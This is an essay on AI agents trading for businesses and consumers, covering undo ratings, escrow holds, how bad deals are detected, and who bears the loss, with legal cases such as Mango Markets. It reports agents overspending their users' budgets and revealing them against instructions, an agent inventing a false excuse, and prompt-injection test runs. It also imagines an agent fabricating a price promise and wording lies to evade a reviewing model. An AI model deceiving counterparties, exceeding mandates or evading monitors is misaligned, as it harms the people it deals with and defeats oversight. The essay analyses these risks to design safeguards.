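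The survey covers research on agents' memory, so it would not include a payment company's refund system. But it identifies something commercial agents would need, a way to trace which actions relied on a bad record so that the company can repair the effects. If the wholesaler's agent noted the price record behind each sale, a manager who found the $40 error could list every affected order at once. Without those notes, the manager would have to search the orders for suspicious prices. According to the survey, an agent has to link each action to the records behind it when it acts, since nobody can reliably reconstruct the link later.

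Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, found a similar imbalance in 63 papers, technical documents and other public materials about agents. Monitoring records were clearly visible in 37 of them, points where someone could intervene in six, and means of recovery in only two. The count covers only what developers make public, so companies may have recovery tools they don't describe. Even then, a customer choosing an agent can't rely on an undo feature the company hasn't disclosed.

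### Rating actions by how easily they can be undone

If only some actions are reversible, a system could let an agent take those alone and ask a person about the rest. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, divide actions into five classes:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone |
| Restorable | The agent's side can restore exactly what was there before | Act, then notify |
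| Compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable result at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | Never act alone |

A change can be undone exactly only if the system has a full record of the earlier state, the user can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A completed sale to another company fails the last two conditions, so the agent's deployer can hope for compensation at best.

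Waghmare and Sufi used these classes to rate 536 tools that agents can call, such as functions that read a file or send a message. They rated 333 as having no effect. Of the other 203, they rated 115 irreversible and only 18 compensable. These are draft ratings, produced with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed a sample, also with AI help, and rated 148 tools. Only 75 of those ratings matched the draft, and 67 were more cautious. Sufi left two more tools unrated, both from the payment company Stripe, for lack of evidence about how they worked.

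They then tested an approval rule on records of 2,158 earlier agent runs. In 949 of these, researchers had planted malicious instructions in material the agent would read, and the other 1,209 were benign. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the action that carried it out was identifiable in 29 of those. The new rule would have asked for approval before that action in all 29. A simpler rule, which distinguished only between reading and changing things, would have asked in 18.

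The improved rule would have triggered only slightly more requests for approval across the benign runs than the simpler one, 1,904 compared with 1,895. Both averaged about 1.6 per run.

This is weaker evidence for rating reversibility than it appears. All 11 extra cases came from treating the opening of a web page as a possible leak once the agent had read private data. When the test treated web pages as ordinary reading, the result fell back to 18. The recorded runs also used functions outside the 536 rated tools, so the test could not show whether those ratings were right. Every run used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now well out of date. Nobody observed what the agent or its user would have done after a request.

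A smaller set of experiments may be more useful for commerce. In them, an agent edited a file, someone else edited it, and the system then tried to undo the agent's change. Restoring the saved copy erased the other person's work every time. A method that compared the versions kept that work if the two edits were in different paragraphs and left the file alone if they were on the same line. The 600 resold tablets are a similar case, because restoring the warehouse's records from before the sale would erase the later customers' purchases.

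### Escrow and delayed settlement

Stopping the agent and undoing its work both become easier if the money and goods stay within reach for a while. In escrow, a third party holds them until the two sides have met agreed conditions. Suppose an agent buys a $900 laptop with a stablecoin:

1. The agent sends $900 to an escrow company.
2. The company tells the seller that it has the money, and the seller ships the laptop.
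3. The user checks the laptop and confirms that it is the right one.
4. The company pays the seller.

If the user reports receiving the wrong laptop, the company holds the $900 until the two sides agree or someone with authority decides. This gives the user some of the protection of a chargeback on an otherwise irreversible payment. It also protects the seller, because the company has the money before the laptop ships.

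A smart contract can replace the escrow company for some deals, but Chan and colleagues note that it needs a reliable digital source for any facts about the physical world. It could release the money when a courier's system records a delivery, though it could not easily verify that a television was suitable for gaming.

Delayed settlement uses a waiting period instead of conditions. The deal goes through after, say, 24 hours unless somebody raises a valid objection. The DAO's withdrawal rules gave its investors similar protection in 2016.

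Stock markets also have a delay, but they have been shortening it. Under the 2011 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, brokers generally had up to three business days to exchange money and shares. The United States cut this to one day in 2024. A long delay is also risky because either side may run out of money before it pays.

The main objection to all these methods is that they slow deals down, and speed is often the reason for using an agent. Interest is a small part of the cost, about $55 to hold $400,000 for a day at 5% a year. Losing a customer who needs the goods this afternoon may cost much more, and a day's delay could ruin a sale of fresh fish or a last-minute hotel room. The terms need to limit the grounds for cancelling, so that neither side can use the hold to wait and see where the price goes.

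Asking for approval has a similar drawback. Of the 770 benign recorded runs that had originally succeeded in Waghmare and Sufi's analysis, only 119 would have finished without a request under the new rule. To avoid tiring users with constant requests, Shi and DiFranzo would ask for approval mainly just before actions that are important and hard to reverse, since approval after a payment comes too late. Holds could follow the same principle, with an $80 water filter shipping immediately and an unusually large or cheap order waiting.

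### The tablet sale with a settlement hold

A limit on the value of a sale might have missed the wholesaler's error. Suppose its agent needed a manager's approval for any sale above $100,000. At the correct price of $400 each, 1,000 tablets would come to $400,000 and need approval. At the mistaken price of $40, they came to $40,000, so the agent could sell them without approval. A limit on quantity or a minimum price would have caught the error.

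Now suppose the agent has no such limit, but the warehouse holds every order of more than 500 tablets for 24 hours. The buyer's $40,000 also stays in escrow. When the manager reviews the day's sales, all 1,000 tablets are still in the wholesaler's account. A one-hour hold would have ended by then. If the terms of the hold allow cancellation for an obvious price error, the wholesaler keeps its tablets and avoids a $360,000 loss, and the buyer gets its $40,000 back. Without such terms, the wholesaler could face a lawsuit for refusing to deliver.

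The buyer's agent might still promise 600 tablets to other customers during the first hour. It could not deliver them, so nobody would have to give any back, but finding replacements could cost the buyer about $6,000, as it did under the price rule. The agent could avoid this by telling customers that their orders depended on the release of the first order. Some of them would probably then buy elsewhere, so the delay could lose the buyer business even when the original sale is sound.

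The hold would also help a buyer whose agent ordered 1,000 tablets instead of 100 at the correct price. The buyer would have a day to notice that $400,000 was in escrow and, unlike with a chargeback, could ask to cut the order before the wholesaler shipped anything.

In the version where the buyer's agent invents an earlier promise of $40, the wholesaler has a day to search its records for it. When it finds none, it can cancel for misrepresentation while it still has the tablets, which leaves the buyer to decide whether to sue. The smaller lie that produced a price of $389 is harder to catch. The hold would apply because of the order's size, but a manager who saw a 2.75% discount would have little reason to look further. Checking every claimed promise would catch the lie, but honest customers with large orders might then have to wait so that the wholesaler could avoid an occasional $11,000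 loss.

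## Can a mistaken or manipulated deal be recognised in time?

A 24-hour hold on the tablets helps only if someone recognises the problem before the hold ends. The other remedies also require somebody to tell an error from a bad bargain, and deception from hard bargaining. This is the first point on which the positions differ. Defenders of finality doubt that anyone can do this reliably. Exchanges avoid most of the difficulty by looking at the price. Courts will examine what each side knew and said, even if that takes years. Supporters of holds need less certainty than a court does, because a suspicion may justify a day's delay even when it would not justify cancelling the deal.

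Part of this disagreement is factual. Experiments in which agents bargain with each other give some idea of how deals go wrong and whether the people the agents represent notice.

### Agents that break their users' limits

In their 2025 experiment, Zhu and colleagues had nine models, in every pairing, negotiate the prices of 50 real products from electronics, vehicles and real estate. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which another model had estimated. The buyer's agent had one of five budgets, ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. Its instructions were to reject any price above its budget, and the seller's agent had instructions never to sell below the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, no price could satisfy both, so the agents should have walked away. Each negotiation could last up to 30 rounds.

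Some agents made deals that broke their user's limits. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, had the worst record. It went over budget at an overall rate of 11.76% as a buyer and sold below cost at a rate of 7.91%. Bargaining skill did not guarantee that an agent would respect its user's limit. OpenAI's o3 was the strongest negotiator of the nine agents, yet it went over budget at a rate of 2.73%, compared with 0.36% for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini.

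Payments over budget are the easiest failures to recognise, because a program can compare the final price with the budget and refuse the payment. Overpayments within the budget were harder to spot, because only a comparison with the retail price would have exposed them. Some buyers' agents with generous budgets paid more than the retail price, often after the seller's agent had asked how much they could spend. Many buyers' agents readily revealed their budgets, despite instructions not to do so unless necessary, and the sellers' agents then based their offers on the answer. It is hard to call the seller's question manipulation, since car sellers routinely ask it.

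The agents also bargained less when they had more to spend. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the budget where buyers did worst than at the budget where they did best. Weaker models did worse against stronger ones. In 39 negotiations that all the compared pairs completed, three weaker models paid about 1% to 2% more when buying from DeepSeek-R1 than DeepSeek-R1 paid when buying from a copy of itself. When selling to DeepSeek-R1, they accepted about 7% to 14% less. A user who overpaid by 2% would have seen nothing unusual about the purchase or its price.

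The experiment was a simulation with simple instructions, and newer models probably break explicit spending limits less often. But better models do not necessarily close the gap between a strong agent and a weak one, because both can improve while one remains well ahead.

### Bias in a whole market

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source simulation of a market with many participants. Agents for synthetic consumers and businesses go through the whole process of a purchase, from search and enquiries to possible negotiation and payment. The researchers use the simulation to measure how much consumers and businesses gain from trading through agents, and how vulnerable the agents are to manipulation and bias.

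Simulation helps here because bias is hard to see in a single purchase. If an agent tends to accept the first adequate offer it receives, each purchase may look sensible, and the pattern will appear only when someone compares many purchases with the offers the agent passed over. A real customer rarely sees those offers. A business that learned to answer first would profit from the bias without saying anything false, so a rule against deception would not apply. A drawback of simulation is that invented customers can't report whether they were happy with what they got.

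### Whether people notice a worse deal

In Project Deal, Anthropic ran a marketplace where AI agents traded real belongings for 69 of its San Francisco staff. Four versions of the market ran in parallel with the same people, and the employees carried out the 186 deals from one of them. In two versions, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. The participants did not know about this difference, and nobody could intervene once the bargaining began.

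Opus, the stronger model, got better results than Haiku. In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals each. Across all four markets, 161 items sold at least twice, so Anthropic could compare prices for the same item. An Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are large given the median price of $12. One broken folding bicycle went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

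The participants mostly didn't notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. These averages could hide deals that were unfair in opposite directions, but Anthropic also asked people to rank their results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. If they had all chosen at random, a split at least that uneven would have occurred about a third of the time.

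The participants could see all four sets of results side by side, which is much more than an ordinary customer can see. But the sums were small, the participants were volunteers dealing with their colleagues, and only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. People might check a deal more carefully if they were buying a $20,000 car. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that user complaints will reveal most bad deals.

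Anthropic also found that telling agents to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold, or on prices after adjusting for the higher asking prices of aggressive sellers. An official who searched agents' instructions for aggressive language would therefore learn little about which deals had gone badly.

In Project Deal, an employee offered a day with her dog, and another employee's agent explained its slow reply by saying it had been busy "moving into my new place". The agent had made this up, and Anthropic suspects that the model was imitating a person online. The invention was harmless, and the outing took place. But an agent could just as easily invent a cheaper offer from another shop, and a seller might lower its price in response. To the seller, that would be deception, even though the buyer had not planned it.

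### Mango Markets

All of these experiments involved small or imaginary losses. The Mango Markets case involved about $110 million, so it was easy to recognise that something had happened, but US courts have had much more trouble deciding whether it was a crime.

Mango Markets was an exchange that ran on smart contracts and let users borrow cryptocurrency against the value of their holdings. In October 2022 the trader Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to push up the price of the exchange's own token, MNGO. The software valued his holdings at the inflated price and let him borrow about $110 million from other users' deposits. Prosecutors say he never intended to repay it, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. Eisenberg called what he did a "successful and legal trading strategy".

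Eisenberg first negotiated a deal to return part of the money and keep the rest as a "white hat" bounty, a reward that software projects normally pay to people who report a flaw. The exchange's users got something back much sooner than a lawsuit would have allowed, but they were bargaining with someone who already had their money. Cointelegraph's *CFTC files suit against Avraham Eisenberg for market manipulation in Mango exploit* reports that, despite this deal, he faced a civil lawsuit from the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures and similar contracts. Federal prosecutors also charged him with three crimes.

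His trial opened in New York in April 2024. Axios' *Crypto trader disputes talk of manipulation in Mango Markets case* (2024) predicted that his lawyers would rely on the idea that "code is law", and reported that they were already sensitive about how the word "manipulation" might come up. The jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities market manipulation and wire fraud. On 23 May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, overturned the whole verdict.

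### What the ruling turned on

The judge had different reasons for different charges. The judge threw out the two commodities convictions because of venue, the requirement that prosecutors bring a case in a district connected to the crime. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that prosecutors had not tied Eisenberg's trading closely enough to New York. This part of the ruling did not decide whether he manipulated the market.

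The court also did not accept that an action is authorised whenever software makes it possible. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the alleged manipulation included trades in MNGO on other exchanges. The court assessed those trades by their effect on the wider market, so what Mango's own code allowed was not relevant to them.

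The wire fraud charge was different, because the judge found too little evidence that Eisenberg had made a false statement. Mango had no terms of service, and nothing at the trial showed that a user who chose "borrow" had to promise to repay. The judge thought the function could just as well have been labelled "access collateral". Prosecutors also argued that Eisenberg had implied his collateral was valuable. The judge replied that the software had measured its value automatically, so Eisenberg had made no false statement about it.

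The acquittal may not be final, because prosecutors have appealed. In a filing of 22 December 2025, reported by DL News, they argued that the ordinary meaning of "borrow" includes an intention to repay. They also cited instructions in Mango's user guide for borrowers to pay interest and keep their accounts above a minimum standard of financial health until they repaid the loan. The second argument seems better, because a borrower could have read the guide before taking the loan.

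Prosecutors also made an argument that matters more for AI agents. They said there was no meaningful difference between Mango's algorithm and the programs that banks use to approve loans. On that view, a person can commit fraud by misleading a program even if nobody at the bank read the application. If a court required a human to have believed the lie, companies that left their negotiations to software would lose much of their protection against fraud.

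### Two more juries

In another New York case, one directly involving trading bots, prosecutors accused two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, of stealing about $25 million in cryptocurrency from traders on Ethereum. Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025) reports that the jury heard three weeks of evidence and deliberated for three days without agreeing. The judge declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025. Within days, prosecutors asked for a new trial as soon as February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Crypto Brothers Should Face New Trial Next Year, US Says* (2025).

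At a hearing in 2026, prosecutors argued that the brothers had deceived the bots with bait transactions. James's lawyer, Patrick Looby, replied that those transactions included no promise about the order of the trades, and cited Eisenberg's acquittal, as DL News reports. The defence in both cases is essentially that exploiting another program's assumptions is not a lie.

Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist* reports that a Manhattan jury took about two hours to convict a man of fraud and money laundering after a theft of more than $53 million from another crypto exchange. So the technology alone does not explain why the earlier jury could not agree.

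The buyer's agent that invents a promise of a $40 price is much harder to defend than Eisenberg, because it makes a specific, false claim in plain language. Conversations between AI agents contain many more specific claims than an exchange where users only press buttons, so a court will often have a definite statement to examine. A marketplace could also help by publishing terms that forbid false statements and artificial trades, since the lack of terms counted heavily in Eisenberg's favour.

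Courts are too slow to help recognise a mistaken or manipulated deal in time. More than three years after Eisenberg's trades on Mango, prosecutors and his lawyers were still arguing about what to call them. The people who controlled Mango did not have to decide whether he was a criminal before they responded by pausing or changing the platform.

### Three signals

A marketplace can try to catch a bad deal before settlement in three main ways. It can compare the price with a reference price, check whether an agent has breached its mandate, or read the negotiation log. The table applies these checks to the tablet sale, where the usual price is $400, and includes the smaller lie that lowered the price to $389.

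| Signal | Outdated price of $40 | False promise of $40 | False promise of $389 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from a reference price | Shows a 90% gap but not its cause | Shows the same gap but not the lie | Shows a 2.75% gap, which looks like an ordinary discount |
| Breach of a mandate | Finds nothing unless the wholesaler set a minimum price | Finds nothing unless the wholesaler set a minimum price | Finds nothing unless the minimum was above $389 |
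| Log of the negotiation | Shows an honest offer and acceptance, and perhaps a note of doubt | Shows the claim but not whether it is true | Shows the claim but not whether it is true |

The price is the quickest signal to check, and the wholesaler can check it without the buyer's cooperation. But the reference price has to come from a reliable source. If the marketplace took it from the wholesaler's own records, it would compare the outdated $40 with itself and find no gap. An outside price is safer, although Eisenberg's trades show that someone with enough money can move that too. His loan would have passed a check against the market price, because he had changed that price.

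Prices for used goods also vary a great deal without any error. Haiku sold the folding bicycle for 42% less than Opus did, and a lab-grown ruby for 46% less ($35 instead of $65), though nobody mistyped a number or lied in either sale. A marketplace that flagged every sale 30% below the going rate would have flagged both, but with an 80% threshold it would miss most mistakes on goods like these.

A mandate is a better guide to what one side wanted, but it helps only if the user wrote down the limit that matters. If the wholesaler told its agent to sell at the price in the company's records, the agent followed its instructions when it offered $40. The buyer's agent probably didn't breach its mandate either, since few companies tell an agent to reject a bargain. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, every buyer had a budget and every seller knew its costs, so counting breaches was simple, but real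 instructions will often be much less complete.

Of the three signals, only the log can distinguish the two versions of the $40 sale, because the price and quantity are the same in both. A reader who finds a claim about an earlier promise in the log knows to check whether anyone made that promise. But a missing record at the wholesaler does not prove that nobody did, since a salesperson might have agreed to $40 on the phone and forgotten to write it down. The log would also be little use if each company kept its own copy and the copies differed.

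People can't read every negotiation, so a marketplace would probably use another AI model to review the logs. GPT-4o did a simpler version of this in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, reading each round to find the latest price and decide whether the buyer had accepted. Judging whether a statement was honest is much harder, especially when the facts needed to check it are in another company's records. A dishonest agent may also choose its words to get past the reviewing model.

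Some errors would not trigger any of the three signals. In Project Deal, an agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the price was unusual or that either agent lied, and the buyer's agent knew only what it had learned about him in an interview of less than ten minutes. Only the user could have recognised the mistake, and the experiment didn't let him see the purchase before it was final.

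### What would show that detection is good enough

Whether a bad deal can be recognised in time depends partly on how rare bad deals are. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 deals involve a serious mistake or a lie, and that a detector catches 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 99,900 sound deals, it will produce 999 false alarms, so about 11 in every 12 deals it flags will be sound.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to a flagged deal. If the warehouse only holds the goods while a manager reviews the sale, supporters of holds could reasonably accept 11 unnecessary delays to catch one serious error. If the marketplace cancels flagged deals automatically, 11 buyers will lose a purchase they were entitled to for each bad deal it stops, which is the outcome defenders of finality fear most.

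The experiments so far have not measured how well someone with only the price, the mandate and the log could pick out the bad deals. Zhu and colleagues counted how often agents broke their limits, and Anthropic measured how much a weaker agent cost its user. A convincing test would need a record of what each deployer wanted, written before the bargaining began, because people can easily change their account afterwards. Anthropic's interviews were a good start. The researchers would also need to know which deals contained errors and which contained lies, and report the missed cases separately for each. Otherwise, a detector that caught every misplaced decimal point but no lies would score very well if most of the bad deals involved misplaced decimal points.

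The test should also include agents that know the rules, because results from agents that don't try to avoid detection will be too optimistic. Several people should review the same logs independently. If they often disagree about whether an agent lied or merely bargained hard, as the jurors in the Peraire-Bueno case disagreed about the evidence, a more accurate program would not solve the problem, because there would be no agreed answer for it to match.

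Finally, the test would have to measure how long each check takes. The price check could flag the tablet sale within seconds, but a search for an earlier promise might take the wholesaler's staff an afternoon. Without a hold, even a review that was always right would come too late for the 600 resold tablets if it took two hours.

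## Who should decide, and who should bear the loss?

Even if a marketplace recognised every bad deal within seconds, someone would have to pay for the ones it couldn't prevent. The agent can't pay, because software owns nothing and courts can't order it to pay damages, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) points out. The loss has to fall on the deployer, the counterparty, the agent's supplier, or a later buyer of the goods.

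### Who could have avoided the error most cheaply

Like defenders of finality, economists who study contracts often want a loss to fall on whoever was best placed to prevent it. The economists mean the party who could have prevented it at the lowest cost, so that nobody pays for an expensive precaution when a cheaper one would work.

Suppose the wholesaler's old price list has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing the $360,000 loss, which is an average loss of $360 a year. Setting a minimum price in the selling agent's software would cost the wholesaler $100 a year, while checking all the wholesaler's offers would cost its customers $2,000 a year. Only the minimum price costs less than the average loss, so the wholesaler should bear the loss.

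The answer can change once the $40 offer arrives. If the buyer's agent already knows that the tablets usually cost $400, it can easily ask whether the price is right. *The Economics of Agency Law and Contract Formation* (Rasmusen, 1995) makes a similar point about people who deal with human agents. They have no say in whom the other company hires, but they are present when the agent places the order, so they can catch a gross error or contact the company directly.

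Rasmusen compares several rules for an agent's mistaken order. The other side has no reason to take care if the order always binds the agent's company, and the company has none if the order is always void. Splitting the loss gives both sides an incentive to take care, but generally not one of the right strength. Rasmusen also considers enforcing the order unless the other side was careless, which resembles the American rule that a mistaken party can cancel a contract if the other side had reason to know of the mistake.

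*Mistake in Contract* notes that enforcing mistaken contracts may lead people to take excessive precautions. A wholesaler that had a manager approve every price might spend more on salaries than it had ever lost through errors.

Nobody seems to have measured what these precautions cost for AI agents. A marketplace could replace the invented figures above with real ones by recording what each side spent on checks and how many errors the checks caught. The answer would probably differ between a wholesaler that sets up its own agent and a household that can't change how its agent works.

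### When a buyer may keep quiet

A buyer who notices the $40 price could prevent the loss by speaking up, but there are good reasons to let some buyers keep quiet. *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts* (Kronman, 1978) gives the best-known one. *Mistake and Disclosure in a Model of Two-Sided Informational Inputs* (Borden, 2008) recounts Kronman's main example, the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur, which spent heavily on aerial surveys in Ontario and found signs of minerals under a farm. The company then paid $500 for an option to acquire the mining rights for $18,000. The deposits turned out to be worth about a billion dollars, although the sellers had kept a right to a tenth of the profits.

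Kronman thought the company should be free to say nothing. If it had to reveal what it knew, the sellers would raise their price, and companies would stop paying for surveys. This argument applies to information a buyer deliberately searched for, but not to information found by luck.

Saul Levmore, another legal scholar, pointed out that staying silent doesn't protect a buyer well, because the seller can ask whether the buyer knows of any minerals, and a refusal to answer would give the secret away. Levmore would therefore let such a buyer lie. Even that argument doesn't justify lying by the agent that invents an earlier promise of $40, because its lie doesn't protect any research.

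Kronman's argument is weaker for an agent that searches the web for pricing errors, even though that search is also deliberate. The surveys found minerals that might otherwise have stayed in the ground, whereas the agent finds only a mistake that the wholesaler will discover that evening. Borden describes a similar dispute over an 1815 tobacco sale in New Orleans. A merchant named Organ learned overnight that the War of 1812 had ended and bought 111 hogsheads of tobacco soon after sunrise, before the news became public at eight o'clock. Kronman thought such purchases helped carry useful news to farmers through the price. Robert Birmingham replied that Organ's lead was too short to help anyone, so the purchase only moved money from one merchant to another. Buying the $40 tablets before the wholesaler's evening review likewise only moves money from the wholesaler to the buyer.

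Courts don't follow Kronman's distinction closely. *Common-Law Disclosure Duties and the Sin of Omission* (Krawiec and Zeiler, 2005) analysed 466 decisions from more than 200 years. Courts were no more likely to require disclosure of information found by chance than of information found by searching. They were more likely to require it when the information was found by chance and the other side also had less access to it. This is good evidence about what judges do, but it doesn't show whether Kronman's rule would produce better results.

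A right to cancel can also give an informed buyer a reason to speak up, because the buyer no longer gains by staying silent. Rasmusen and Ayres (1993) model this in *Mutual and Unilateral Mistake in Contract Law*, using a case about a cow that the seller thought was barren but that turned out to be pregnant. Suppose the pregnant cow is worth $900 to the seller and $850 to the buyer, so a mistaken sale wastes $50. If the seller can cancel, a buyer who knows about the pregnancy will say so, and the sale won't happen. If the buyer doesn't know either, the seller must pay to undo the sale.

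Suppose buyers know in half of these cases. If undoing a sale costs $200, the right to cancel costs $100 on average and saves $50, so letting mistaken sales stand would be better. If undoing a sale costs $20, the average cost falls to $10 and the right is worth having. Cheap, automatic reversal would therefore strengthen the case for a right to cancel. But the model assumes that the truth about the cow becomes known after the sale, so a seller can't invent a mistake.

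### How a free right to cancel invites abuse

Suppose a buyer's agent orders 100 tablets every Monday at the market price of $400 and can cancel until Friday without giving a reason. By Friday the market price is equally likely to be $420 or $380.

| Going rate on Friday | Buyer's result if the order is binding | Buyer's result with free cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| $420 | Gains $2,000 | Keeps the order and gains $2,000 |
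| $380 | Loses $2,000 | Cancels and loses nothing |
| Average | $0 | Gains $1,000 |

The buyer makes about $52,000 a year at the seller's expense without ever having made a mistake. A person might find it tedious to check every order against Friday's price, but an agent could easily do it for thousands of orders.

One reply is to charge for the right to cancel. A fee of $10 per tablet with each order would offset the buyer's average gain. Alternatively, the seller could charge $20 for each tablet canceled, which would remove the profit from dropping an order when the price falls. A company that had ordered 100 tablets instead of 10 might still gladly pay $1,800 to cancel the other 90. A household on a tight budget would find such fees harder to pay, even after an honest mistake.

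A short deadline leaves less time for the price to move. The Hong Kong exchange's rules for derivatives, HKEX's *Error Trade Handling Procedures*, give traders ten minutes to report an error in a simple futures or index options trade and 30 minutes for stock options. The exchange then immediately warns the whole market that it may cancel the trade. If tablet prices typically moved by $1 in ten minutes, the buyer's average gain would fall from $1,000 an order to $50. But a deadline that short only helps people whose software monitors for errors, because a shopper who discovers the mistake on opening the box would always be too late.

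An exchange can also refuse to cancel a trade unless its price was far from the market price at the time. The Monday orders would not qualify, because the buyer paid the market price. IOSCO's *Policies on Error Trades* (2005), a consultation by the international body of securities regulators, found that most futures exchanges had set a price range within which they would not cancel trades. BrokerTec Futures Exchange's *Rule 405 Procedures for Correcting Errors* was especially strict. A trade inside its range stood even if both sides wanted to cancel, and the exchange ignored errors in quantity. A company that ordered too many tablets at the correct price would be much better off under a rule that let it cancel for a fee.

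These rules show that exchanges take the risk of abuse seriously, but not how much abuse the rules prevent. A marketplace for agents could measure this by randomly assigning buyers different cancellation fees and deadlines. Honest typing errors should be about equally common whether the price later rises or falls, so if most cancellations came after a fall, buyers would probably be using the right to cancel to escape bad bargains.

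### Later buyers and hedged traders

In nearly every US state, Section 2-403 of the Uniform Commercial Code lets a buyer whose purchase is voidable pass good title to customers who pay in good faith, even if the buyer obtained the goods by fraud. The customers who bought the 600 tablets would therefore normally keep them in both versions of the sale.

A customer who had reason to be suspicious is in a weaker position. A dealer who paid $390 for a $400 tablet could easily show good faith, but one who paid $100 might have trouble. If a Singapore court held the first sale void because the buyer knew about the mistake, the buyer would have had no title to pass on, and all the customers could in principle lose their tablets.

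Securities markets also tend to protect later trades. Under a Canadian rule in CIRO's *Trading in a Marketplace*, when a trade is cancelled, a later trade that happened because of its price still stands unless both parties agree to cancel it or a market official thinks it should be cancelled too. The rule covers trades that relied on a bad price rather than resales of the same goods, but in both cases the later buyer relied on a deal that nobody had yet questioned.

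Cancellation can also hurt a buyer who has already made an offsetting trade, as the options exchanges recognised. Suppose a trader buys an option for $1 from a firm whose software has malfunctioned, and immediately sells an identical one for $3 on another exchange. The trader expects to make $2. If only the first exchange cancels its trade, the trader must buy a replacement to deliver. If the replacement costs $5, the trader loses $2 because of another firm's error.

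Traders faced this risk in August 2013, when a software fault at the bank Goldman Sachs caused a large number of bad trades in the options markets. According to Reuters (2014), some exchanges cancelled the trades and others did not, so traders who had bought on one exchange and sold on another could be left with a position they thought they had closed. But Goldman would have lost far more if most of its trades had stood.

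The Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee, a group of mostly academic experts, used the Goldman case to argue against cancelling completed trades in its 2013 statement *Breaking Bad Trades*. It worried that traders would be less willing to buy during a crisis if they couldn't tell which trades would stand. Thomas Peterffy, who founded the brokerage Interactive Brokers, made the same objection to the options exchanges' plan for a common rule.

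The committee preferred price bands, with an option for a trader to waive them and accept the consequences. Agents could use a similar option. A wholesaler holding a real clearance sale could mark its $40 offer as deliberate, so the buyer's agent would know that the wholesaler couldn't later call the price a mistake. The agent that read an outdated price list would not have been instructed to add the mark.

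When the goods are gone, money has to replace them. In the tablet sale, the buyer could return the 400 unsold tablets for a refund, but a court would have to decide how much the buyer owed for the other 600. The buyer paid $216,000 less than the usual price for those. Its profit would cover most of that difference if it resold them for $390 each and made $210,000, but only a small part if it resold them for $100 each and made $36,000.

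Courts can reduce what an innocent person must repay if they have already passed the benefit on. Lawyers call this defence change of position. If a court limited the innocent buyer's payment to its $36,000 profit, the wholesaler would bear the other $180,000. A buyer whose agent had lied would have a much weaker defence and might owe the full $216,000.

How often money would have to replace goods depends on how fast agents resell what they buy. The experiments with trading agents don't track goods past the first buyer. A marketplace could record how much of each purchase the first buyer still held after ten minutes, an hour and a day. If first buyers still held most goods after an hour, quick cancellation could usually return them, and disputes like the one over the 600 tablets would be rare.

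### One fault in thousands of deals

A faulty update to a popular agent could spoil the same order for all its users, whereas a clerk who misreads a request usually spoils only one. Suppose the update causes 20,000 people to buy the wrong $30 water filter. Together they lose $600,000, but none of them would hire a lawyer to recover $30.

McCormack, the head of the American Arbitration Association, and Hoffman consider this problem in a 2026 paper, *Agentic Commerce Needs Legal Infrastructure*. In an interview with Consumer Finance Monitor, they discussed the prospect of class actions over errors repeated in thousands or millions of transactions. They also raised ratification, the rule that a company can become bound by an unauthorised deal if it learns of the deal and then accepts it. A company that kept shipping goods after the first complaints might be bound by thousands of mistaken orders.

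A class action would suit the question of whether the update was faulty, because the answer is the same for everyone. It would be less suitable for deciding whether each sale should stand, because some users may have asked for the filter they received, some may have seen a review page, and the orders may have gone to hundreds of shops.

The American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* summarises the paper's main argument that courts will apply doctrines that weren't designed for autonomous agents, with results that are likely to be expensive, inconsistent and hard to predict. McCormack and Hoffman don't expect the market to solve this by itself, so they want the companies building agent commerce to design the legal arrangements now. Their prediction is plausible, but it can't be tested until courts have decided some of these cases.

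The AAA has begun to propose such arrangements. American Arbitration Association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce* lists four things that people must be able to establish in a dispute:

- who was ultimately behind an action
- on whose behalf they were acting
- what the parties agreed to, and on what terms
- what authority the agent had, and where it ended.

In June 2026 the AAA and the technology company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol, an open standard meant to record some of this. According to Trinsic's *AAA and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce*, it is supposed to address the lack of verifiable terms, a clear legal jurisdiction and an agreed way to resolve disputes. The Paypers' *AAA and Integra Ledger Launch Agentic Commerce Legal Protocol* reports that it works alongside payment systems such as x402. For the 20,000 filter orders,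 a common record would let software quickly separate users who had asked for a different filter from those who got what they requested.

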